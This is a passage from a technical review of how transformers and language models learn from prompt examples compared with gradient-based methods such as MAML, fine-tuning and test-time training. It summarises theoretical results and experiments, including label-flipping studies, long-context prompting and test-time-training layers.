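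Kwon proves a related result for a single layer of linear attention. Suppose one group of training tasks uses only the first and second weights of a linear function, and another group uses only the second and third. A task that uses all three weights has zero probability in training, but it is a combination of directions that training covered, so the trained layer generalises to it. On a task that also uses a fourth weight, the layer's error grows with the angle between the task and the directions covered in training.

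This happens because a linear attention layer learns a separate step size for each direction. Training gave the layer nothing to learn in the fourth direction, so the best step size there is zero, and the layer ignores whatever the examples contain about the fourth weight. MAML would lose its guarantee in the same way if its outer loop also learned a step size for each direction, because every further step would multiply the gradient in the fourth direction by zero. Consistency therefore requires an update rule that can move the weights in every direction the new task needs, which a test-time gradient alone does not guarantee.

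Adding examples to the prompt can't fix a mismatch between training and test tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that longer test prompts never raise the error of linear attention, but they reduce only one term of it, which behaves like noise.

A deep transformer can specialise in ways that a single linear layer can't, so training on tasks that cover every direction may still not be enough. In the experiments of Goddard and colleagues, even the smallest cap contains weight vectors that span all ten dimensions, yet transformers trained on small caps failed elsewhere on the sphere.

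### New inputs instead of new tasks

Goddard and colleagues changed the tasks but not the distribution of inputs, and they suggest that this may have made generalisation easier. Garg and colleagues' table also shows larger errors for rescaled inputs than for rescaled tasks. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a change of inputs can cause a single softmax attention layer to fail.

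In their setting, every input is one of a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors, and each vector appears equally often in the prompt. The layer learns to attend to examples whose input equals the query and to copy their labels. At test time, the inputs come from a different set of perpendicular vectors.

The formula of Deng and colleagues gives a simple example when the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both inputs by 45° gives new inputs along (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the query (1, −1), the attention scores of the right and wrong examples differ by as much as in training, so the layer still works. For the query (1, 1), which points in the average direction of the training inputs, both scores are zero, so the layer gives equal attention to the right and wrong labels and can do no better than chance. More copies of the same examples wouldn't change this split, so the layer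 isn't consistent, even though finding the matching example is as easy as before.

If the new inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs, every query has this problem, but small rotations do little harm. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) likewise derives a penalty for shifted inputs that is proportional to the distance between the training and test distributions. The penalty applies to the gap between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor. The ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty depends only on the new task.

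Deng and colleagues also study the gradient-based remedy of fine-tuning the attention layer on the shifted inputs. This lowers the error on the new inputs to the level that training had reached on the original ones. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that handled the original inputs, and Deng and colleagues prove that it can make the layer better or worse on those inputs, depending on the shift. It keeps strengthening the layer's attention to the right examples among the original inputs, but it can either strengthen or weaken attention to the wrong ones.

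## Do prompt examples and weight updates teach a language model different things?

Researchers seldom run MAML on large language models because it takes too much memory. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) points out that MAML must keep a copy of the model's weights for each task. *MAML-en-LLM* (2024), a rare attempt, used GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights. It estimates that training on k tasks at a time takes k + 2 times the memory of the model itself, while training without an inner loop takes twice the memory of the model. Training on eight tasks at a time would therefore take five times as much memory as training without an inner loop.

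Most studies of language models therefore compare prompting with ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on new data by gradient descent. Their results apply only partly to MAML. Fine-tuning takes the same kind of gradient step as MAML's inner loop, but no outer loop has prepared the language model's weights for such steps. If fine-tuning fails to teach something, the same steps might teach it from a better initialisation. Fine-tuning also usually takes hundreds of steps, while MAML takes a few.

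### MAML and in-context tuning on the same tasks

The most direct comparison, by Chen and colleagues, is several years old and used models that are tiny by current standards. It compared MAML with in-context tuning, their method of training a language model on many tasks with the examples in the prompt. One collection, LAMA, had 29 tasks, each about a relation between two things. The model was given the first and had to choose the second from a list of 21,000 words. The other collection had 204 yes-or-no classification tasks, 73 of which were used for testing. The LAMA scores are percentages of correct first guesses. On the classification tasks, random guessing scores 50.

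| Method | LAMA, BERT-Base (110M weights) | LAMA, BERT-Large (340M) | Classification, GPT-2 Medium (345M) | Classification, GPT-2 Large (774M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an untuned model, five examples | 14.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| Training on instructions, no examples | 14.6 | 18.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| First-order MAML, five examples | 16.9 | 21.4 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Training on instructions, then fine-tuning on five examples | 20.0 | 23.9 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
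| In-context tuning, five examples | 19.6 | 24.3 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

In-context tuning beat MAML in every column. But on GPT-2 Large, MAML with five examples did worse than a model given only the task's instructions. MAML's training apparently went badly there, which fits Chen and colleagues' description of the method as unstable and sensitive to its settings. As noted earlier, gradient steps themselves don't explain MAML's lower scores.

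The number of examples may also matter. Chen and colleagues cite a concurrent study of MetaICL, a model trained much like theirs, in which in-context tuning did worse than instruction training followed by fine-tuning. That study used 16 examples per task, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger number helped fine-tuning more.

### The same facts in a prompt or in the weights

A model can learn facts as well as labelled examples. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could draw conclusions from new facts. They either put the facts in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them.

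One dataset described fictional celebrities in 3,600 training examples. For the celebrities used in the test, these examples always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in training, and these belonged to other celebrities. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as an inability to reverse the order it was trained on.

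The training loss helps explain the failure. A gradient step on a sentence that starts with the name makes the description more probable after the name, but the loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts the name after the description. In a linear layer, as shown earlier, a training example affects a new answer only if its input overlaps with the query. Here the trained input is the name, and the query is the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can match the description in the query with the same description in the sentence and find the name beside it.

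The gap was smaller on other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of facts about 110 categories, replaced the real words with invented ones, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. In-context learning was moderately better than fine-tuning at reversals and at deductions such as "dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded, so dogs are warm-blooded". The fine-tuned model reversed some facts correctly here, perhaps because it could also infer the answer from related facts. When the training data gave only one fact about a category, in-context learning had almost no advantage. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests, including deductions, when the facts were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them.

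As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues propose using in-context learning to improve the fine-tuning data. The model reads the training set in its prompt and writes rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which the researchers add to the fine-tuning data. This raised fine-tuning to about the level of in-context learning on the celebrity test and above it on many of the other tests. The added sentences contain no new information, but they state conclusions that were only implicit in the original training data.

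Later work suggests that this remedy teaches the model particular answers but not how to reverse facts in general. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that reduce the reversal problem. Each worked only if it made the model predict the name as well as the description. The model's internal representations suggest that it stored the two directions separately, with little sign of a single shared fact.

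Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. Fine-tuning still failed on the celebrity test, even with 16 attempts per question. They also fine-tuned the model on a second network of facts without adding written conclusions for it. On these facts, a model trained with written conclusions for the first network did no better than one trained without them.

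They had more success using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing before answering. Written reasoning brings facts from the weights into the context, where the model can combine them. The skill carried over to the second network, and the model matched in-context learning on some deductions. For strict reversals, the model had to propose names one after another, recall each description and check it against the question. This method uses each fact only in the direction it was learned, but it fails if the right name never comes up or the model misjudges the match. It beat plain fine-tuning but remained well below in-context learning.

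### Learning a grammar

Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning when the task was to learn a pattern from many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They used artificial languages with known grammars, which no model could have met in pretraining. The models had to give correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. On this test, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

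Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 after enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning than with prompting when both methods used the same examples, and the gap grew with more examples. When the researchers changed rules of the grammar after training, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

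These results are consistent with those on reversals. Every string follows the grammar, and the fine-tuning loss directly rewards predicting such strings, whereas in a reversal the training loss never rewards producing the answer that the test requires. Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the symbols used in the strings, and it did worst with tokens that had hardly appeared in pretraining.

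Ghosh and colleagues blame unequal conditions for much of the disagreement in earlier work. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning used different models or numbers of examples for the two methods, while one that favoured prompting fine-tuned for only a single pass over the data. The task also matters, because they found that fine-tuning generalised better to shifted data on MNLI, a dataset of ordinary English sentences, which it did not do on their artificial languages.

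### Different changes inside the model

Prompting and fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy and still change a model differently. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in Llama and Mistral models, using about 9,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They fine-tuned the models to about the same accuracy as prompting with five examples, then looked for clusters in the activations at the last token of each question.

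With five examples in the prompt, the early layers grouped the questions by subject. In Llama 3 8B, the match between clusters and subjects reached 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. Fine-tuning left the early layers less organised by subject but made the late layers group the questions more clearly by the letter of the answer. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since five extra questions give the early layers much more text to recognise the subject from.

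The outputs also diverge as learning proceeds. Ghosh and colleagues compared which strings were easy or hard to predict under each method. The two rankings were similar when the models had partly learned a language and became less similar with more examples. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt's effect on representations in Gemma 2 models depends on the task, so one pattern of clusters can't serve as a general signature of in-context learning.

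### Do demonstrations teach a task or identify it?

Prompt examples can improve accuracy without teaching the relation between inputs and labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones. They tested six language models, with up to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets, using 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than five points, with average drops of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. The models still scored much higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

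Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text typically reduced it by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and how to format the answer. The model already learned how to classify a review as positive or negative during pretraining.

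MetaICL, which was trained specifically to learn from examples, lost the least with random labels, at most 0.9 points. This is less surprising given that it was trained on ordinary datasets, where "positive" always means positive, without the label shuffling that Santoro and colleagues used.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, showed that measuring accuracy had hidden much of the effect of random labels. They measured the probability that Llama and Falcon models gave to the correct label. For Llama 2 70B on a news classification task, random labels reduced this probability by more than half on average. The harm also grew with the number of examples, and Min and colleagues had tested no more than 16 examples.

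Kossen and colleagues then tested the models on a task that could not have been in their pretraining data. They showed the models private messages between two of the researchers and asked who had written each one. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and the Llama 2 models improved with more examples. A language model can therefore learn a new relation from its prompt, although it may not need to on familiar tasks.

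### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, which carry no information, flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts the model's knowledge. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models 16 examples per class and marked positive reviews as negative and vice versa. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a low score meant the model had followed the prompt. As they flipped more labels, smaller models' scores changed little, and even the largest GPT-3 model's score fell only to chance. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, compared with the 9.7% it would have scored if it had reversed every answer.

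In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had no familiar meanings to rely on or override. Larger models again did better. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, improved results with these invented labels but made models worse at following flipped ones. It apparently strengthened the models' reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than their ability to learn from examples.

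*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes reversing this loss by fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels, which have the same effect as shuffled ones. The training restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though it included none.

Kossen and colleagues dispute that large models fully override what they learned in pretraining. In their tests, models followed flipped labels more often than chance but remained less certain than with normal labels, and the gap stopped shrinking as examples were added. A strong prior alone wouldn't cause this plateau. If a Bayesian learner started with odds of a million to one against flipped labels, and each example were nine times as probable if the labels were flipped, seven examples would make flipping the more likely explanation. A lasting plateau suggests that the models don't weigh examples this way.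 The models also gave more weight to examples near the query, so their answers depended on whether the normal or the flipped labels came last.

More recent results are mixed. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that flipped labels swayed larger models more easily. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the flipped label for only 51.6% of reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, about the rate expected from random guessing. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned flipped relations, including recurrent models with just over a billion weights. Models with attention gained the most from extra examples.

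The number of examples may explain some of the failures. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model did adopt flipped labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples than to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone did very poorly on flipped yes-or-no answers, while fine-tuning, which updates the weights, did much better. With fewer than ten examples, however, part of fine-tuning's apparent lead came from the model answering almost at random, which scores better than confidently giving the old answer.

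### Prompts with thousands of examples

Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, but their tasks offered few possible answers. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested tasks with up to 151 labels. A version of Llama 2 7B that could read 80,000 tokens gained 36.8 points on average when the prompt grew from 10 to 1,000 examples. A model can't learn what 151 labels mean from ten examples, so it had much more to learn from a longer prompt.

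Fine-tuning needed more data than prompting to do as well. With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. On most datasets, LoRA never overtook the long prompts. Fine-tuning all the weights gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than would fit in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar difference when they taught a model invented rules for transforming formulas. In-context learning was better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

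The long prompts seem to work mainly by letting the model find relevant examples, much as a metric-based learner does. When Bertsch and colleagues let each example attend only to nearby examples, but let the query attend to all of them, accuracy barely changed, so the model didn't need to combine the whole set into one rule. Selecting relevant examples in advance also became less useful as prompts grew. On a set of banking questions, its advantage over random selection fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500.

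Which examples are next to each other in the prompt still affects accuracy. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 examples by label, so that most neighbours had the same label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points.

More examples don't help with every task. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that Gemini's accuracy rose steadily on knowledge-heavy tasks but not on some reasoning tasks, such as tracking objects that change places. Examples add information about a task but no extra computing steps, which object tracking may need. Larger models can also stop improving well before they have seen all the examples, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B did on a task with 151 labels and 3,000 examples.

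*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) derives limits for both methods, assuming that the examples and the query are independent draws from one task. Prompting can gain no more than the information about the query in the examples that fit into the context window. Fine-tuning can use all the examples, but it can gain no more than its weight changes can store. For instance, 1,000 trainable numbers with 16 bits each can store at most 16,000 bits. Both limits include an allowance for correcting the model's initial predictions. If the fine-tuning limit is below what prompting already gains, fine-tuning cannot match prompting, however much data it uses.

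When all the examples fit into the context window and the model retains them, fine-tuning can do better only if the model doesn't use all the information in its context. In that case, the results of Ghosh and colleagues would suggest that many models made poor use of the strings in their prompts.

### What lasts and what is lost

Fine-tuning changes every later answer, whereas prompt examples affect answers only while they are in the input. Fine-tuning therefore takes less computation when the model is used repeatedly. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when the computation per answer matters, though running a separate fine-tuned model for each of many tasks could cancel this advantage.

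Because weight updates persist, fine-tuning can also damage earlier abilities. Chaudhry and colleagues mixed the model's original instruction and reasoning data into every fine-tuning run to keep it from forgetting those skills. Lampinen and colleagues included question-and-answer examples for a similar reason. MAML's usual test procedure avoids the problem by resetting the model to its initialisation after each task, but this also discards what the model learned from that task.

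Prompts, by contrast, cause interference that ends when the text is removed, because the weights haven't changed. Lampinen and colleagues found that the model did worse with long contexts, so for their largest datasets they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made in-context learning much worse.

Fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models with examples in their prompts. When the examples were random, the models' ability to learn from context fell steadily during training. When the examples were similar to the query or offered a useful contrast, that ability stayed about the same or improved. Random examples seldom help with the query, so training favors storing answers in the weights over drawing them from the prompt.

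## What do gradient steps at test time add to a model that already learns in context?

A model can combine in-context learning with gradient steps. RL², for example, scored higher on unfamiliar tasks when gradient steps also updated its weights. The effect of the steps depends on what they can change, which ranges from a few input numbers to the weights of a language model.

### Gradient steps on an input vector

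CAVIA, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, is a variant of MAML whose inner loop leaves the network's weights alone. The network takes a short vector φ as an extra input. For each new task, φ starts at zero, and the inner loop moves it by a gradient step on the loss over the task examples:

φ′ = φ − α ∇_φ L(φ, θ)

The outer loop trains the weights θ, which stay fixed at test time. Like the examples in a prompt, the vector φ′ is therefore an input that specifies the task for a fixed network, but a backward pass computes φ′.

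In the line example, suppose the network outputs (2 + vφ)x, where v is a trained weight. Its slope starts at 2. On the two examples with slope 3, one step of size α moves φ to 2.5αv, so the slope becomes 2 + 2.5αv². A step size of 0.4 with v = 1 gives the correct slope of 3, and so does 0.1 with v = 2. The outer loop can thus make up for a badly chosen step size by changing v. When Zintgraf and colleagues varied the step size from 10⁻⁶ to 10 on sine-wave tasks, CAVIA was robust, while MAML did well only within a small range.

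CAVIA's squared error on the sine waves was 0.84 with one number in φ and 0.21 with two, which is the number of ways the waves differed. MAML changed about 1,600 weights and had an error of 0.33, or 0.24 when its network also had two extra inputs. The two numbers in φ varied smoothly with the height and phase of the wave, so the gradient steps were identifying the task.

Conditional neural processes, which are amortised learners, compute such a vector in a forward pass with a separate encoder. When completing photographs of faces from 100 random pixels, they had an error of 0.016 with a 128-number vector. CAVIA, which uses a gradient step instead of the encoder, had a slightly lower error of 0.014 with a vector of the same size, though the encoder's score came from an earlier paper.

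Adapting so few parameters also lets the network grow without overfitting the examples. On one-example MiniImagenet tasks, CAVIA's accuracy rose from 47.2% with 32 filters per layer to 51.8% with 512. MAML's fell from 48.1% with 32 filters to 44.7% with 64, although its other settings were not retuned. CAVIA adapted 100 parameters on these tasks and MAML more than 30,000. Like ANIL's success, this suggests that the benchmark requires little adaptation, a point Zintgraf and colleagues also make.

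*GradMem* (2026) applies a similar idea to transformers. Its gradient steps change only the embeddings of a few memory tokens. The loss measures how well the model can reconstruct a text from these tokens, so the method needs no labels. As in MAML, an outer loop learns the starting values, so a few steps are enough.

### Layers with an inner loop

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) build gradient steps into the forward pass. Their test-time-training layer takes the place of attention. Its hidden state is the weight matrix W of a small model f, and the layer trains f on each token x as it arrives:

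loss: ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(θ_K xₜ; W) − θ_V xₜ‖²

update: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

output: zₜ = f(θ_Q xₜ; Wₜ)

Ordinary training sets the three θ matrices, which produce a key, a value and an attention query, as in a transformer. The small model learns to predict each value from its key, and the layer then applies that model to the attention query.

Suppose the keys and values are the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), f multiplies the key by a single weight that starts at 2, and each step adds 0.1 times the error times the key. The first example moves the weight to 2.1. The error on the second example is then 6 − 4.2 = 1.8, so the weight moves to 2.46, and the output for the query 4 is 9.84. If the layer had computed both errors with the starting weight, the weight would have reached 2.5 and the output would have been 10, as with one MAML step.

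Sun and colleagues prove that a layer is the same as linear attention if f is linear, W starts at zero, and the layer always computes its errors with that starting W. When a language model with 125 million weights instead computed the errors with a W updated every 16 tokens, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) fell from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement from any change they tried. Learning the starting value of W, as MAML would, raised perplexity from 15.23 to 15.27, but later versions didn't train stably without it.

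In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, these layers did about as well as Mamba on contexts of 2,000 tokens and better on those of 8,000 and 32,000. A version in which f is a two-layer network used long contexts better than the linear version, but it ran more slowly than its number of arithmetic operations would suggest.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replace the single gradient step with a full solution. At every token, their layer solves ridge regression on all the keys and values so far, with a penalty Λ. Leaving out a factor that lets old tokens fade, the output for an attention query q is

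z = G (H + Λ)⁻¹ q, where G = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

In the line example, G is 15 and H is 5, the same totals that formed the sufficient statistic. With Λ = 0.1, the slope is 15/5.1 = 2.94 and the output is 11.76.

MesaNet approximates the solution with an iterative solver instead of inverting the matrix directly. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a linear attention layer, and the solver can stop once the error is small enough. A user can therefore use more computation on the same context, which an ordinary transformer doesn't allow. With up to a billion weights, MesaNet had lower perplexity than other recurrent models but was worse than transformers at recalling details from the context.

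### Do these layers compute test-time gradients?

A gradient step at test time changes a model's weights, so whether this layer takes one depends on whether W counts as weights. The layer does compute the gradient of a loss on new data, using an update rule that a designer chose. But Sun and colleagues call W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". The θ matrices and the rest of the network stay fixed, and W returns to its starting value before each new text.

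It makes more sense to treat these networks as forward-pass learners with a hand-written update rule than as models that take gradient steps at test time. The equivalence with linear attention is a strong reason for this. If W counted as weights, linear attention would also compute test-time gradients, and the classification would depend on how a programmer chose to write the same calculation. Training can't replace the update rule with memorised tasks inside the layer, though other layers may still memorise tasks.

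MAML's consistency argument doesn't apply to them either, because the loss here compares predictions with values that the trained matrix θ_V produces, rather than with the task's labels as in MAML. If θ_V discarded the part of a token that contained the label, no number of gradient steps would recover the label.

### Training a language model on the examples in its prompt

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) change the weights of a whole language model by training only the small matrices that LoRA adds. They tested this mainly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

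For each puzzle, they turned the examples into a small training set. Given three examples, for instance, they put two in the prompt and trained the model to predict the third, then repeated this with each of the others left out. They also rotated and flipped the grids and swapped colours, which produced up to 250 training prompts. After the updates, the model answered the puzzle with the original examples in its prompt. The gradient steps therefore improved the model's in-context learning on that puzzle instead of replacing it.

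A Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, fine-tuned on other puzzles, solved 18.3% of the 400 public validation puzzles. With test-time training, it solved 47.1%. Part of this gain came from voting among answers to rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle rather than from the gradient steps. The same method reached 53.0% when applied to another group's fine-tuned model. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 82.8%, so gradient steps are not the only effective use of extra computation at test time.

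Smaller experiments show which parts of the training mattered. A model with one billion weights solved 29 of 80 puzzles, about six times as many as without test-time updates. It solved 11 fewer when it trained on single input–output pairs with no other examples in the prompt, and 16 fewer without the rotations and other transformations. Those transformations work only because a rotated puzzle still follows the same kind of rule. The researchers added that knowledge, which isn't in the examples themselves.

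BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, doesn't allow such transformations. The gain there was smaller, and it came from the updates alone. Each task had ten examples:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 50.5% |
| Weight updates on single input–output pairs | 51.5% |
| Weight updates on prompts with one example left out | 57.8% |

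The updates helped most on tasks with a regular structure, such as closing brackets in the right order, where they raised accuracy by 20 to 50 points. They lowered accuracy by two points or more on two tasks, including evaluating Boolean expressions, where it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that such tasks need step-by-step computation, which weight updates don't supply, but they leave the question open.

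Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 ARC puzzles on one A100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes each, which is slow for a method that answers one puzzle at a time. The model also needs a separate set of added matrices for every puzzle. Sharing one set across tasks solved fewer ARC puzzles, but it helped on BIG-Bench Hard, where the instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart.

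### When one update helps

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) calculate the benefit of a single update in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*. Their model is one layer of linear attention pretrained on noiseless linear tasks with d inputs. At test time, the prompt holds n examples of a new task. One gradient step then trains the layer to predict the labels of k further examples from that prompt.

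If always answering zero gives a loss of 1, and the pretraining tasks favoured no direction, the loss before the step is about d/(n + d). The step lowers it by about

k/(k + d) × d³/(n + d)³

The gain shrinks quickly as the prompt grows. The k training examples could also have been added to the prompt instead. The last column of the table covers this case by applying d/(n + d) to the longer prompt, assuming a layer pretrained for that length.

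| Examples in the prompt | Loss before the step | Loss after a step on d more examples | Loss with those d examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| d | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 3d | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

More context is better than a gradient step in every row, and the formulas imply the same for any n and k. So when the new task resembles the pretraining tasks, the gradient step is worthwhile in this model only if the extra examples don't fit in the prompt or take too much compute to read for every query.

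The result changes when, for example, the pretraining tasks never used one of the inputs and the new task uses only that one. As with the fourth weight in Kwon's example, the layer ignores this input however long the prompt is, but a gradient step can make the layer use it. With 500 inputs, 250 examples in the prompt and no limit on the training examples, the formulas of Gozeten and colleagues give a loss of about 1.22 before the step and 0.40 after it.

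In this case, a layer that started with all its weights at zero would do even better, with a loss of about 0.02. The pretrained weights for the other inputs only add noise, and one step can't both learn the new direction and cancel them. Even when the tasks match, the pretrained start is better only while training examples are scarce. With d/2 examples in the prompt, starting from zero is better once k exceeds about 0.9d. Experiments with GPT-2 showed the same reversal.

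Gozeten and colleagues also fine-tuned TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables, on 1,000 examples of each new dataset. With 200 examples in its prompt, the fine-tuned network almost matched the original network with 1,000, so it processes a much shorter prompt for each query. They describe this as a fivefold reduction in examples, but the fine-tuning used all 1,000.

### A learned initialisation for long texts

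A language model can also take gradient steps on ordinary text, because each next token serves as a label. This is called dynamic evaluation, and the standard version starts from pretrained weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead train the initialisation for these updates, as MAML does, in language models with up to three billion weights.

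The model reads a text in blocks of b tokens. After each block, it takes one step on the average next-token loss:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

The outer loop minimises the average of the losses ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over many training texts by differentiating through all the steps. Each text is a task, in which the model first predicts each token as a query and then trains on it as an example. MAML needs separate datasets for its outer loop, while this method can use any long text.

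In a small test with attention removed, gradient steps from ordinary weights were only slightly better than no steps, but steps from a trained initialisation came close to the performance of full attention over texts of 128 tokens.

The full model keeps attention, but only over the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of its blocks. To limit forgetting, each of these blocks has a second feedforward layer that never changes at test time. On books of 128,000 tokens, the three-billion-weight model had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent designs, fell further behind full attention as the text got longer.

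The model was already ahead within the first 1,000 tokens, before it had taken a gradient step, so some of the advantage doesn't come from the updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the model's starting weights need to suit only the current block, because later updates will adjust them, whereas fixed weights have to suit every position in the text.

The updates also failed to store exact details. The model found a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text only 5% of the time, the same rate as the same design without updates, compared with 86% for full attention. Differentiating through the steps also slowed training. It took 3.4 times as long as with full attention on 8,000-token texts, the length used for most of the training, although it was slightly faster on 128,000-token texts.

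### Updates to released models in 2026

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested what gradient steps add to models that were not trained for them. The models could attend only to about the last 2,000 tokens and took one gradient step after each block of text. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had an average loss of 3.093 without updates and 2.922 with them. Extending its attention to 32,000 tokens without updates lowered the loss only to 3.091, so in this case more context did not replace the gradient steps.

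But the updates recovered almost nothing when an answer depended on text outside the 2,000-token window. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B, which also predicted books better with the updates. RULER and BABILong test whether a model can find and use facts in long texts. The last task in the table is to classify US Supreme Court cases by subject.

| Test | Full text in context | Last 2,000 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens, after updates on the full text |
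|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| Supreme Court cases | 57% | 53% | 53% |

Saka concludes that the gradient steps adapt the model to a text's vocabulary and style, while attention copies particular facts. The steps made reading take 1.34 to 1.49 times as long.

The benefit also depended on the model's architecture. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, three of every four attention layers are linear attention layers, which already update a weight matrix as each token arrives, much like the layers of Sun and colleagues. Gradient steps lowered the loss of these models by less than 1%, compared with 5 to 8% for models with ordinary attention. Saka attributes this to the linear layers already doing most of what the gradient step would add. The models come from different releases, so other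 differences may contribute, but we would expect this result from the formal equivalence.

A different training target may help with recall. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) also adds updates to released models, but its training target is the model's own hidden state at the next token. This raised RULER scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models with up to eight billion weights. These gains are much smaller than the losses in Saka's table for models that couldn't attend to the full text.

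### Models that write their own training data

A model can also choose what to learn from a text before its weights change. Saka mentions SEAL, a 2025 method in which a language model writes its own fine-tuning data. Saka then tests two ways to store a particular statement in the weights.

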